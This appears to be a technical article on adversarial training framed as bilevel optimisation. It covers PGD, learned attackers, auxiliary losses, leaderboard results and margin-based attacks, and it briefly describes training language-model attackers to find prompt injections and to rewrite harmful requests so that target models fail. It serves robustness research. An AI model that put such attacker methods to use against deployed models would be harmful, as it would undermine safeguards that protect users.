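# Bilevel Formulations of Adversarial Training with Learned Attackers

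## How adversarial training becomes a nested optimisation problem

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Researchers first developed the method on small image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, and have since applied it to language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a language model reads. OpenAI then used this attacker to train GPT-5.6 to resist them.

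In either setting, one optimisation problem is nested inside another. An attacker searches for inputs on which the target model, the one developers are trying to make robust, does badly. Training adjusts the target model's parameters, θ, so that it does better on the inputs the attacker finds. The attacker can be a fixed procedure or a second trained network.

### The standard min-max problem

For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is large when an image classifier with parameters θ gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training looks for a θ that makes the average loss over the training images small, but the resulting classifier has a well-known weakness in that small changes to an image can make it choose the wrong label. In an example from MIT lecture notes, a classifier labels a picture of a pig as an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for the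 eye to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, but only 6.4% when a simple attack shifted each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training against such attacks requires first deciding what an attacker may do. Let δ be the perturbation, the change the attacker makes to the image, and let S be the set of allowed perturbations. A common choice of S for colour photographs lets each pixel value move by at most 8 in either direction on its scale of 0 to 255, written ±8/255. Some limit is necessary because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

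The standard problem is then:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E means the average over images and their labels. The inner problem is the maximisation over δ, which finds the allowed change to a given image that most increases a given classifier's loss. The outer problem is the minimisation over θ, which finds the classifier whose worst-case loss is smallest on average. This is a min-max problem because the outer level minimises the same loss that the inner level maximises. It is also zero-sum, since whatever the attacker gains, the target model loses.

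Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics around 1940, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still takes this one as its starting point. The formulation is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If some θ brings the value close to zero, practically no perturbation in S fools the classifier, whatever method an attacker uses, because the maximum already covers them all. But the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody knows how to compute reliably for a deep network, so in practice a search replaces it.

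The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name it climbs: it is descent on the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and one step of their training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each one a random starting perturbation within ±8.
2. Holding θ fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
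3. Project back onto the allowed set. A pixel value that stood at +7 and has moved to +9 returns to +8.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until there have been seven of each.
5. Holding δ fixed, show the classifier the perturbed images with their correct labels and make one ordinary update to θ.

The next batch starts from new random perturbations. The final update treats δ as a constant, although a slightly different θ would have led the search to a slightly different δ. The update therefore omits the response gradient, which is the part of the gradient that comes from this dependence.

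PGD finds a harmful perturbation but does not guarantee that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient search rarely misses a much worse perturbation, though it can't rule out an isolated peak that gradients do not lead to. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, was 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Both figures are now out of date, but the training method is still in use.

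Each update to the classifier needs seven extra gradient computations for the attack. Taking one large step instead of seven small ones reduces this computation, but it failed at larger perturbation sizes in the same experiments. The network overfitted to the one-step attack and showed no robustness against PGD, so the quality of the inner solution matters a good deal.

### Leader and follower

A min-max problem forces both levels to share a loss. A bilevel problem doesn't. Its general form is:

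min over u of F(u, v∗(u)), subject to v∗(u) ∈ argmin over v of G(u, v)

F is the upper objective and G is the lower one. "Argmin" means the set of choices that minimise G, so the constraint requires v∗(u) to be a best choice of v for the given u. Evaluating F at a particular u therefore requires solving the lower problem for that u first. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) defines bilevel problems by this dependence and lists adversarial machine learning among their applications.

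The terms "leader" and "follower" come from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm commits first and another reacts. For example, a government (the leader) sets a road toll to raise revenue, and drivers (the followers) pick the cheapest route given that toll. The government has to work out how drivers will respond before it can tell how much a toll would earn. This isn't a min-max problem, because the drivers are trying to minimise their own costs rather than the government's revenue.

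In adversarial training the target model usually leads and the attacker follows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write it this way:

min over θ of E [ L_target(θ, x + δ∗(θ), y) ], subject to δ∗(θ) ∈ argmin over δ in S of L_attacker(θ, x + δ, y)

If L_attacker = −L_target, the perturbation δ∗(θ) that minimises the attacker's loss maximises the target model's loss. Substituting δ∗(θ) into the upper line therefore replaces the loss there with its maximum over S, which gives the standard problem, min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L_target(θ, x + δ, y) ]. Min-max is thus the special case of the bilevel problem in which the attacker's loss is the negative of the target model's.

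When the attacker's and target model's losses are exact opposites, two perturbations that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the model, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks. With separate losses, the choice can make a large difference to the model, so the formulation has to specify how the attacker breaks ties. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) treats the learner as the leader and makes the "pessimistic" assumption that ties are broken against it.

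Adversarial interpolation training, an example given by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, uses separate losses for the attacker and the classifier. The attacker scores a perturbed image by how closely the classifier's internal features for it resemble those for a clean image, while the classifier trains on an ordinary classification loss. A bilevel formulation allows separate losses, but bilevel problems are hard to solve. Even when both levels are linear, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method efficiently solves every instance.

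Which player leads is also a modelling choice. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead has the attacker move first by writing a prompt, and the target language model replies after seeing it. This matches the order of events in a conversation, while putting the target model first matches deployment, where a developer releases a model and attackers then study it. In the remaining formulas here, the target model is the leader.

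### One attacker for all the data

So far, each image has had its own δ. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so the inner problem has about 150 million unknowns. PGD searches for an image's δ from scratch each time the image is used in training. PGD is a fixed attacker, meaning that people designed its procedure by hand and the procedure doesn't improve during training.

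A learned attacker replaces all those separate perturbations with a single network g_φ, where φ stands for the network's own parameters. It takes in an image, perhaps with extra information such as the target model's gradient at that image, and puts out a perturbation. The inner problem becomes:

φ∗(θ) ∈ argmax over φ of E [ L(θ, x + g_φ(x), y) ]

The outer problem minimises the same average over θ, with φ∗(θ) in place of φ. Jiang and colleagues built attackers of this kind to solve the inner problem faster. The attacker's last layer keeps the output inside the allowed set by squashing each value to between −1 and 1, then multiplying it by the largest permitted change.

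The unknown is now φ, and every image shares it. An update to φ that improves the attack on one photograph changes the attack on all the others, so the network can pick up patterns that many perturbations have in common, and what it has learned carries over from one training step to the next. What it loses is the freedom to treat each image separately. For any given θ, the highest average loss that g_φ can reach is at most the average of the separate maxima, and the two are equal only if a single φ yields a worst perturbation for every image at once. A target model can thus do well against g_φ and still have weaknesses that an image-by-image search would expose. (PGD also falls short of the true maxima, so which of them comes closer is a question for experiments.)

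### From pixels to prompts

Text has no counterpart to the ±8/255 limit on pixel changes, because words are discrete. The attacker is instead a language model that writes a prompt. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), it receives a harmful or benign seed request and rewrites it to make the target model handle it wrongly. The target model answers the rewritten request, and a third language model judges the answers.

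The judge's verdict replaces the loss with a reward, which is a loss with the sign flipped, so higher is better for the model that receives it. A bilevel problem requires only an objective and a set of permitted choices at each level, so v need not be a small change to a picture, and G need not be a smooth function of v. The parameters φ can therefore belong to the language model that attacks and θ to the one that answers, with an expected reward as the objective at each level. As before, the game is zero-sum only if the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the target model's.

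The method for solving the nested problem does change, because there is no useful gradient through a choice of words. Both models instead learn by reinforcement learning, from scores on their own attempts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker makes several attempts at the same objective. Training then raises the probability of the prompts that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The usual metric also changes, from robust accuracy to attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a language model fail in the intended way.

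For text, rules define the allowed set S, but less precisely than for images. Paulus and colleagues have the judge decide whether a rewritten request is still faithful to the seed, and they treat an unfaithful one as infinitely bad for the attacker. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter only one tool response, or a set of files without special privileges, and they give an invalid attack a reward of zero. A program can check exactly whether a pixel has changed by more than 8, but another model has to judge whether a new wording preserves the old intent. The guarantee attached to the min-max problem is therefore weaker for text, because nobody can state precisely which attacks it would cover.

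### Auxiliary losses

Few systems train on the attack loss alone. Researchers add auxiliary losses, further terms that reward the target model for staying useful or charge the attacker for unnatural attacks. One template covers most of the variants:

outer: min over θ of clean loss(θ) + λ × attack loss(θ, φ∗(θ))

inner: φ∗(θ) ∈ argmax over φ of attack loss(θ, φ) − μ × penalty(φ)

The clean loss is the target model's loss on unmodified inputs, and the attack loss is its loss on inputs the attacker produced. The weight λ sets how much the attack loss counts in the target model's training objective, and μ sets how much the penalty for violating constraints counts in the attacker's. Papers also use both letters for other quantities. For a fixed attacker that perturbs each image separately, δ replaces φ. The standard min-max problem has no clean loss, and its μ is zero.

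Bullwinkel and colleagues give a text-based example of the outer line. Their target model receives one reward for resisting attacks and another for being helpful on benign prompts. Without the second, a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Each training batch mixes adversarial and benign prompts in a chosen proportion, which plays roughly the same role as λ. For the inner line, Paulus and colleagues penalise the attacker for drifting away from a reference language model, which keeps its prompts readable. Wen and colleagues set the attacker's reward to the negative of the target model's reward, plus a term for correct formatting that only the attacker has.

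The problem is still min-max for any positive λ when μ = 0, but generally not when μ is positive. With μ = 0 the attacker maximises only the attack loss, and because the clean loss does not depend on φ, this also maximises the whole outer sum. Suppose instead that unnatural text is penalised. A string of gibberish causes an attack loss of 5 and carries a penalty of 4, while a fluent prompt causes a loss of 3 and carries no penalty. With μ = 0 the attacker picks the gibberish. With μ = 1 the gibberish scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the fluent prompt scores 3, so the target model trains on the fluent prompt even though the gibberish causes a larger loss. Paulus and colleagues accept this trade-off on the grounds that a separate filter can catch unnatural text.

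Researchers couple the two problems in three ways. Jiang and colleagues keep one shared loss and use the learned attacker to solve the inner maximisation. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) keep the nesting but give the attacker and the target model separate losses. Paulus and colleagues treat them as two players and train both at once. The choice among these approaches depends on whether the target model's update must account for the attacker's response, what the weights on auxiliary losses do, and whether training the attacker makes the target model more robust than a fixed attack would.

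## The first view: one shared loss, with the attacker learned as a faster solver

The most conservative way to use a learned attacker keeps the min-max objective and changes only the method for the inner maximisation. On this view, the objective is already right, because a target model with a low worst-case loss resists every attack in the allowed set, and giving the two players different losses may lose that guarantee. The weak part is the search for the worst perturbation, which is slow and doesn't always find it.

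PGD is slow because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the target model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-step attack as common practice on CIFAR-10 and say that a training iteration then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

PGD also misses some of the loss an attack could reach, and this affects the final model. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, tested this on handwritten digits by slightly modifying PGD. Instead of using a constant step size, their version tried a large step and halved it until the loss rose by enough. Training against this stronger search raised robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% under the stronger search itself. Both runs used the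 same objective. But the repeated trial steps took too much computation for routine use, so Xiong and Hsieh asked whether a network could learn to choose good steps with less computation.

There is good reason to expect that it could, because at any moment in training all the inner problems share the same loss function and network weights and differ only in the image and its label. Even so, PGD solves each problem from scratch. Learned optimisers have a poor record as general-purpose tools, partly because their training becomes unstable over long runs of steps. But in adversarial training, ten steps are enough, and the optimiser only has to work on the images in one training set. The target model also changes little from one batch to the next, so an attacker that works well now should be nearly right for the next batch.

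### Three attackers with different inputs

Jiang and colleagues tried three versions of the shared network g_φ:

- The image-only attacker reads the image x and nothing else.
- The gradient attacker reads x together with the gradient of the target model's loss at x, which has one number for each pixel value.
- The two-step attacker is a recurrent network, meaning that it applies the same weights φ repeatedly. It runs the gradient attacker once, computes a fresh gradient at the perturbed image, and runs the gradient attacker again from there.

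All three squash the last layer's output with tanh and multiply the result by 0.031, or about 8/255. The two-step attacker adds two such outputs, and their sum can exceed the limit, so it also needs a final projection.

One training step with the gradient attacker involves three forward passes and two updates:

1. The target model classifies the clean images. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
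2. The attacker takes in the images and gradients and puts out a perturbation for each image.
3. The target model classifies the perturbed images, which gives the adversarial loss.
4. The attacker's parameters φ move in the direction that raises this loss, and the target model's parameters θ move in the direction that lowers it.

The saving comes from the first item, where one gradient replaces the ten of a ten-step PGD attack. The attacker also adds computation, because it is a convolutional network with three residual blocks that must be trained as well as run.

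In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer image classifier, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with each attacker. They then attacked the trained models with 20-step PGD (PGD-20). They ran each of their methods five times and reported the worst result.

| Attacker used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
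| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |
| Image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 617 |
| Two recurrent steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |

Ordinary training took 107 seconds per epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Training with the gradient attacker took less than half as long as PGD training, and training with the two-step attacker took 39% less time than PGD training. Both attackers also gave higher robust accuracy.

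Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, the published version of the paper, conclude that their method beats existing ones on both accuracy and efficiency. The timings support the efficiency claim better than the CIFAR-10 accuracies support the accuracy claim, because the 47.04% comes from a model they did not train. They took it from earlier work and credited it to Mądry and colleagues, whose own figure for a 20-step attack was 45.8%. The comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is fairer because they trained the PGD baseline themselves. It reached 23.75% under PGD-20, against 28.67% for the gradient attacker and 31.03% for the two-step one. The two-step attacker's gain is about 7.3 points, the same as on CIFAR-10, and the gradient attacker's is slightly larger than it was on CIFAR-10.

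Some of the CIFAR-10 gain disappears under a longer attack. With 100 PGD steps, robust accuracy fell to 47.72% for the gradient attacker and 52.12% for the two-step attacker. The attacker network's design also matters a lot. A slimmer network that shrinks the image internally was faster but less stable. With this network, the two-step attacker ended at 46.12% accuracy under PGD-20 and only 75.36% on clean images.

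### Why an attacker needs the gradient

Training against the image-only attacker left the target model with 94.53% clean accuracy and almost no robustness, roughly the same as a classifier that has had no adversarial training. Xiong and Hsieh measured 95.14% on clean images and 0.01% under ten-step PGD for a wide residual network trained without it.

A rough calculation helps to explain it. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

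L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + gradient · δ

If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the best δ under this approximation changes every value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A network that receives the gradient can easily come close to this δ by multiplying the gradient by a large number and applying tanh, which maps large positive inputs to almost 1 and large negative ones to almost −1. The network can therefore approximate the classic one-step attack from the start, and training can improve on it.

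Without the gradient, the attacker has to predict 3,072 signs from the image alone, even though the right signs also depend on θ, which is not part of its input. Information about θ reaches the attacker only through the updates to φ, and θ has changed again by the time φ has adjusted. The target model has a much easier task, since it can learn to ignore the patterns the attacker currently produces without becoming robust to anything else. Jiang and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to the missing information about the outer problem, and they report that training without the gradient was severely unstable.

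Earlier generator attackers had the same weakness. Baluja and Fischer's adversarial transformation networks (2017) turn an image into an adversarial one in a single pass. AdvGAN (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) does something similar with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Both methods need little computation once trained, but their generators take only the image as input. According to Jiang and colleagues, defences built this way resisted one-step attacks on handwritten digits but failed against PGD on CIFAR.

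### Learning less of the attack

Later methods kept PGD's loop of repeated gradient steps and learned only a part of it.

Xiong and Hsieh learned the update rule. PGD moves each pixel value by a constant amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their attacker instead feeds the gradient to a small recurrent network, which decides how far to move. The network processes each pixel value separately, using the same weights for all of them, and keeps a memory of ten numbers per value between steps. It therefore needs only 120 weights: 10 to read the gradient, 100 to update the memory and 10 to produce the step. An earlier learned attacker by Jang and colleagues (2019), which generates perturbations for whole images with a convolutional network, has 500,944.

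Xiong and Hsieh adapted the network to this task in two ways. They removed the usual constant terms, because a constant would keep pushing the perturbation after it had reached a maximum, where the gradient is zero. They also trained φ on the loss after every one of the ten steps, with a weight of 1 on the first and 10 on the last, so that the attacker would learn to make progress early.

The learned rule is a stronger attack than PGD for the same number of steps. Against a PGD-trained classifier, ten PGD steps left 42.32% accuracy, ten learned steps left 41.07%, and 100 PGD steps left 40.75%, so switching to the learned rule gave about four fifths of the further drop that ninety more PGD steps gave. The benefit to the target model was smaller. On a wide residual network, training with the learned rule instead of PGD raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 45.13% to 45.98%. The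 attacker by Jang and colleagues did worse than PGD, at 44.19%, so learning the attack can also hurt. With TRADES, a training loss that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, the learned rule raised the lowest accuracy from 52.68% to 54.11%. Training took about twice as long as with PGD, because the attacker computes as many gradients and must also learn from them, so the only remaining reason to use the learned rule here is the quality of its results.

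Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xiong and Hsieh give results under AutoAttack, which has since become the usual test. AutoAttack runs four different attacks, including two improved versions of PGD and one that doesn't use gradients, and it needs no tuning. A model is therefore less likely to look robust merely because its evaluators chose a weak attack.

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) did use it. Its attacker learns which operation to apply at each step and how large to make the step. It has seven operations: a move along the gradient, a move along the gradient's sign, a version of each with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and doing nothing, which lets the attack stop early. The attacker chooses among them by attention, the matching mechanism used in language models. It turns the current gradient into a query vector and compares it with a learned vector for each operation. A closer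 match makes an operation more likely to be chosen. For the step size, the attacker takes a weighted average of five candidates, the smallest of which is a ten-thousandth of the largest.

Sampling an operation would normally block the gradient that φ needs, so Xu and colleagues replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation during learning. On each batch, they update θ and then update φ once. Training takes slightly longer, at 970 seconds per epoch compared with 920 for the same method with PGD. The attack is only slightly stronger than PGD. On a fixed robust model, accuracy was 59.67% under ten steps of A2 and 60.22% under ten steps of PGD.

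*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) learns even less of the attack. Its strategy network takes an image and selects three settings for an otherwise standard PGD attack: the largest permitted perturbation (3 to 15), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of steps (3 to 15). The target model then trains on the resulting adversarial example. Because the number of steps is a whole number, no gradient can pass through the choice, so the strategy network learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to its score.

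The strategy network's score has three parts. The first is the target model's loss on the perturbed image, as in any min-max method. For the other two, Jia and colleagues make a trial update to the target model on that image, then check how well the updated model resists a standard PGD attack and how well it classifies clean images. Better results on either raise the score. Jia and colleagues write this as a single min-max problem, but the target model's update uses only the first part. Strictly speaking, the two levels therefore have different objectives, and the attacker's objective partly rewards perturbations that improve the target model.

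The two added terms in the score account for less than half of the gain. On a smaller network, PGD training reached 53.15% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Training with a strategy network reached 53.88% with only the first term and 54.29% with all three. It took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for PGD training. Early in training, the strategy network chose perturbation limits across the whole range. Later it mostly chose a few large ones, well above the limit of 8 used in the tests. Random search over the same settings did worse, which suggests that training against larger perturbations doesn't explain the gain by itself.

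Both A2 and LAS-AT work with several existing training methods. The AutoAttack results below are for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. MART is a loss that treats misclassified images separately, and AWP perturbs the target model's weights as well as its inputs.

| Training method | With PGD | With learned attacker | Gain | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 47.04% | 48.36% | 1.32 | Xu and colleagues |
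| TRADES | 53.08% | 55.03% | 1.95 | Xu and colleagues |
| MART | 51.10% | 52.38% | 1.28 | Xu and colleagues |
| AWP | 54.04% | 54.86% | 0.82 | Xu and colleagues |
| Plain adversarial training | 51.69% | 53.58% | 1.89 | Jia and colleagues |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 0.75 | Jia and colleagues |
| AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% | 1.62 | Jia and colleagues |

The gains are all in the same direction, which is decent evidence of a real effect, but other training choices matter as much or more. The two baselines for plain adversarial training differ by 4.65 points. Jia and colleagues used a version with early stopping, and with PGD it scores higher than the model Xu and colleagues trained with their learned attacker.

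RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, lists an AWP model of the same architecture at 56.17%, higher than either learned-attacker version of AWP in the table. The listed model's clean accuracy matches that of AWP combined with the TRADES loss, which suggests that it used that loss. Changing the outer loss while keeping PGD as the attacker therefore seems to have improved robustness at least as much as learning the attack did.

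### A lower bound on the worst case

Every method that learns only the solver has a limit that follows from its construction. Let R(θ) be the target model's true worst-case loss:

R(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A shared network that stays within S can at best match the average of these separate maxima, and the φ it has at any moment may fall short of its own best:

E [ L(θ, x + g_φ(x), y) ] ≤ max over φ′ of E [ L(θ, x + g_φ′(x), y) ] ≤ R(θ)

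The left-hand side is the loss the target model actually minimises. The first gap exists because φ has had only a limited number of updates, and the second because one network of restricted form has to handle every image.

Minimising a lower bound is a weak way to control a quantity, because the bound can fall while the quantity stays high. Suppose that one target model has a true worst-case loss of 1.0 and the attacker reaches a loss of 0.9. Another has a true worst-case loss of 2.0, but its gradients are a poor guide to strong attacks, so the attacker reaches only 0.3. The outer problem minimises the measured loss, so it favours the second model. Training will therefore tend to find models on which this particular attacker is weak, if any exist.

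The image-only attacker is an extreme case. For the other two, we can estimate the gap because Jiang and colleagues also attacked each target model with the attacker it had trained against. The model trained with the gradient attacker had 49.68% accuracy against that attacker and 47.72% against 100-step PGD. The model trained with the two-step attacker had 52.71% and 52.12%. The shortfalls of about 2.0 and 0.6 points are in accuracy rather than loss, and they are minimum estimates because 100-step PGD may itself miss some successful attacks.

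The same inequality applies to PGD. PGD benefits from searching separately for each image, a learned attacker benefits from its training on earlier images, and A2 gets some of both benefits. A2 becomes PGD if it chooses the sign of the gradient and the same step size at every step, so its best φ must be about as strong as PGD or stronger. The φ that training finds may be weaker, although it was stronger than PGD in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The inequality doesn't apply to LAS-AT, because an attack that may change a pixel value by 15 can cause more loss than the worst attack limited to 8. The training loss of LAS-AT may therefore be above or below R(θ).

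### Where the leaderboard stands in 2026

These experiments are now dated, and the leading CIFAR-10 models use other methods. In April 2026, the top model in RobustBench's table for perturbations of ±8/255 was by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The table is also dated. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on it in July 2026, none published after 2024. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model because of its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduces that to 73.10%.

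None of the top five models depends on a learned attacker. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading model against a fixed attacker that takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255, using the TRADES loss. MeanSparse, in second place, is an addition to that same trained model, and the third-place model is a smaller one from the same paper. The fourth and fifth models come from two studies that Bartoldson and colleagues cite as examples of the usual ten-step attack.

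LAS-AT has two entries in the table, ranked 43rd with 57.61% and 55th with 56.26%. The entry from Jang and colleagues ranks 90th with 34.95%, though it uses a much smaller network. For comparison, the model by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. The table has no entries for Jiang and colleagues, Xiong and Hsieh, or A2.

The leaders' advantage comes largely from data and scale. The table lists one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with several training methods, which allows a rough comparison. With a fixed attacker and no additional images it reaches 57.14%, and LAS-AT raises this to 57.61%. With a fixed attacker and 50 million synthetic images it reaches 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million synthetic images and a larger network. The comparison shows that the lack of a better solver was not the main limit on these models, but learned attackers might still help at that scale,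 because neither LAS-AT nor Jang and colleagues used extra images.

The speed argument is also weaker now, because fixed attacks take less compute than they used to. Mądry and colleagues had found that training against a single large step failed. Wong, Rice and Kolter later made single-step training work by starting from a random perturbation and tuning the step size. RobustBench lists their small network at 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the figure for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

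Recent work on image classifiers still uses fixed attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the outer optimiser and solves the inner problem with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size by a hand-written schedule. That schedule does part of what Xiong and Hsieh's network had to learn. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) instead modifies the target model and tests the change with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, all of which normally rely on PGD.

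Even with a perfect inner solver, the allowed set would include some images that no longer fit their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed by up to 8/255 to fool their best model, and estimated that about 10% had this problem. One picture labelled "horse" had changed enough that people disagreed with the label. The min-max objective still counts the original label as correct for such images, so a stronger search may find more cases in which the target model is penalised for a reasonable answer.

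## The second view: the attacker and the target model need different losses

Even a good learned solver searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective, because a classifier should be judged by how often it picks the wrong label, and some perturbations raise the loss a great deal without causing a mistake. They therefore keep the usual loss for the target model and give the attacker a different one.

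### Why cross-entropy suits only one player

Define a classifier's error on an image as 1 if it picks the wrong label and 0 if it picks the right one. The problem developers would ideally solve is:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of error(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Robey and colleagues start from this zero-sum problem. Gradient methods can't solve it because the error stays constant under almost every small change to θ or δ and jumps under the rest. The standard remedy is to replace the error with a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

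Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. A classifier that picks a wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least log 2. Dividing the loss by log 2 therefore gives at least 1 for every mistake and at least 0 otherwise. This makes it a suitable loss for the target model to minimize, because a low bound guarantees few mistakes. It is not a suitable loss for the attacker to maximize, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

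Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbed versions of an image. For the first, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.11 = 2.21. For the second, the classifier gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only −log 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first version, which the classifier still labels correctly.

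Robey and colleagues state this example for any number of classes K. A correct prediction needs a probability only slightly above 1/K, so its loss can be almost log K, while a wrong prediction can have a loss barely above log 2. A loss between log 2 and log K can therefore come from either a correct or a wrong prediction. For ten classes, this range is 0.69 to 2.30, and it widens as K grows.

A real classifier might never produce both sets of probabilities in the example within the allowed perturbations of one image, so Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier on which the problem occurs. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the scores (logits) −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for its three classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. At the point (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by a distance of up to 0.8.

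The move with the highest cross-entropy leads to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss there is 0.97, but the classifier is still right. A move to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The third class now has the highest score, so the classifier is wrong, although the loss is only 0.92. A longer search wouldn't help the cross-entropy attacker, because it has already found the true maximum of its objective.

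### An objective that matches the error

The replacement is the negative margin. Let f_j(x) be the classifier's score for class j. For each wrong class j, the negative margin is:

M_j(x) = f_j(x) − f_y(x)

It is positive when the classifier scores class j higher than the correct class y. Unlike the error, it changes smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

Proposition 1 in the paper connects the two. Suppose the attacker finds the perturbation and wrong class that together give the largest negative margin, which is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If this value is positive, the perturbation makes the classifier fail. Otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. This holds because whenever the classifier makes a mistake, some wrong class outscores the correct one, so the largest negative margin must be positive. The attacker can therefore maximise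 the error exactly by maximising a smooth quantity for each wrong class.

Putting this attacker together with the usual loss for the target model gives a bilevel problem:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ∗(θ), y) ], subject to δ∗(θ) ∈ argmax over δ in S of max over j ≠ y of M_j(x + δ)

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximises a margin while the target model minimises cross-entropy.

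Robey and colleagues say that the standard formulation "voids all guarantees" on the trained classifier's robustness, which goes too far. With the loss divided by log 2, the following holds for every image and every θ:

worst-case error ≤ loss at the margin attacker's δ∗ ≤ highest loss over S

The min-max objective averages the last of these quantities, so it still bounds the worst-case error rate. The bilevel objective averages the middle quantity, which is a tighter bound. The difference matters when the loss is well above zero, as it is on CIFAR-10, where even the best models misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. Min-max training then partly goes toward inputs like the one with probability 0.11, which the model already classifies correctly. This may still help, since a prediction that is barely correct under attack on a training image could easily be wrong on a test image.

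Both inequalities assume an exact attacker. If gradient search misses the largest margin, a negative result no longer proves that the image is safe.

The argument for the target model's loss also has a gap. A low bound guarantees few errors, but the θ that minimizes the bound may not minimize the errors. Theorists disagree about when the same θ does both under attack. According to Robey and colleagues, two groups claimed that no convex surrogate has the property required for this, even for linear classifiers, and a third group disputed the claim.

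### One search for each wrong class

The algorithm that follows from the bilevel problem is BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack. On CIFAR-10, with nine wrong classes for each image, it works like this:

1. Give each wrong class its own perturbation.
2. For each class j, take a gradient step that raises M_j, then project the result back onto the allowed set.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
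4. Compare the nine final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest.

BETA adversarial training then updates the target model using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the image with this perturbation. This update treats the perturbation as a constant, whereas the update in Fast-BAT, the bilevel method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, accounts for the attacker's response.

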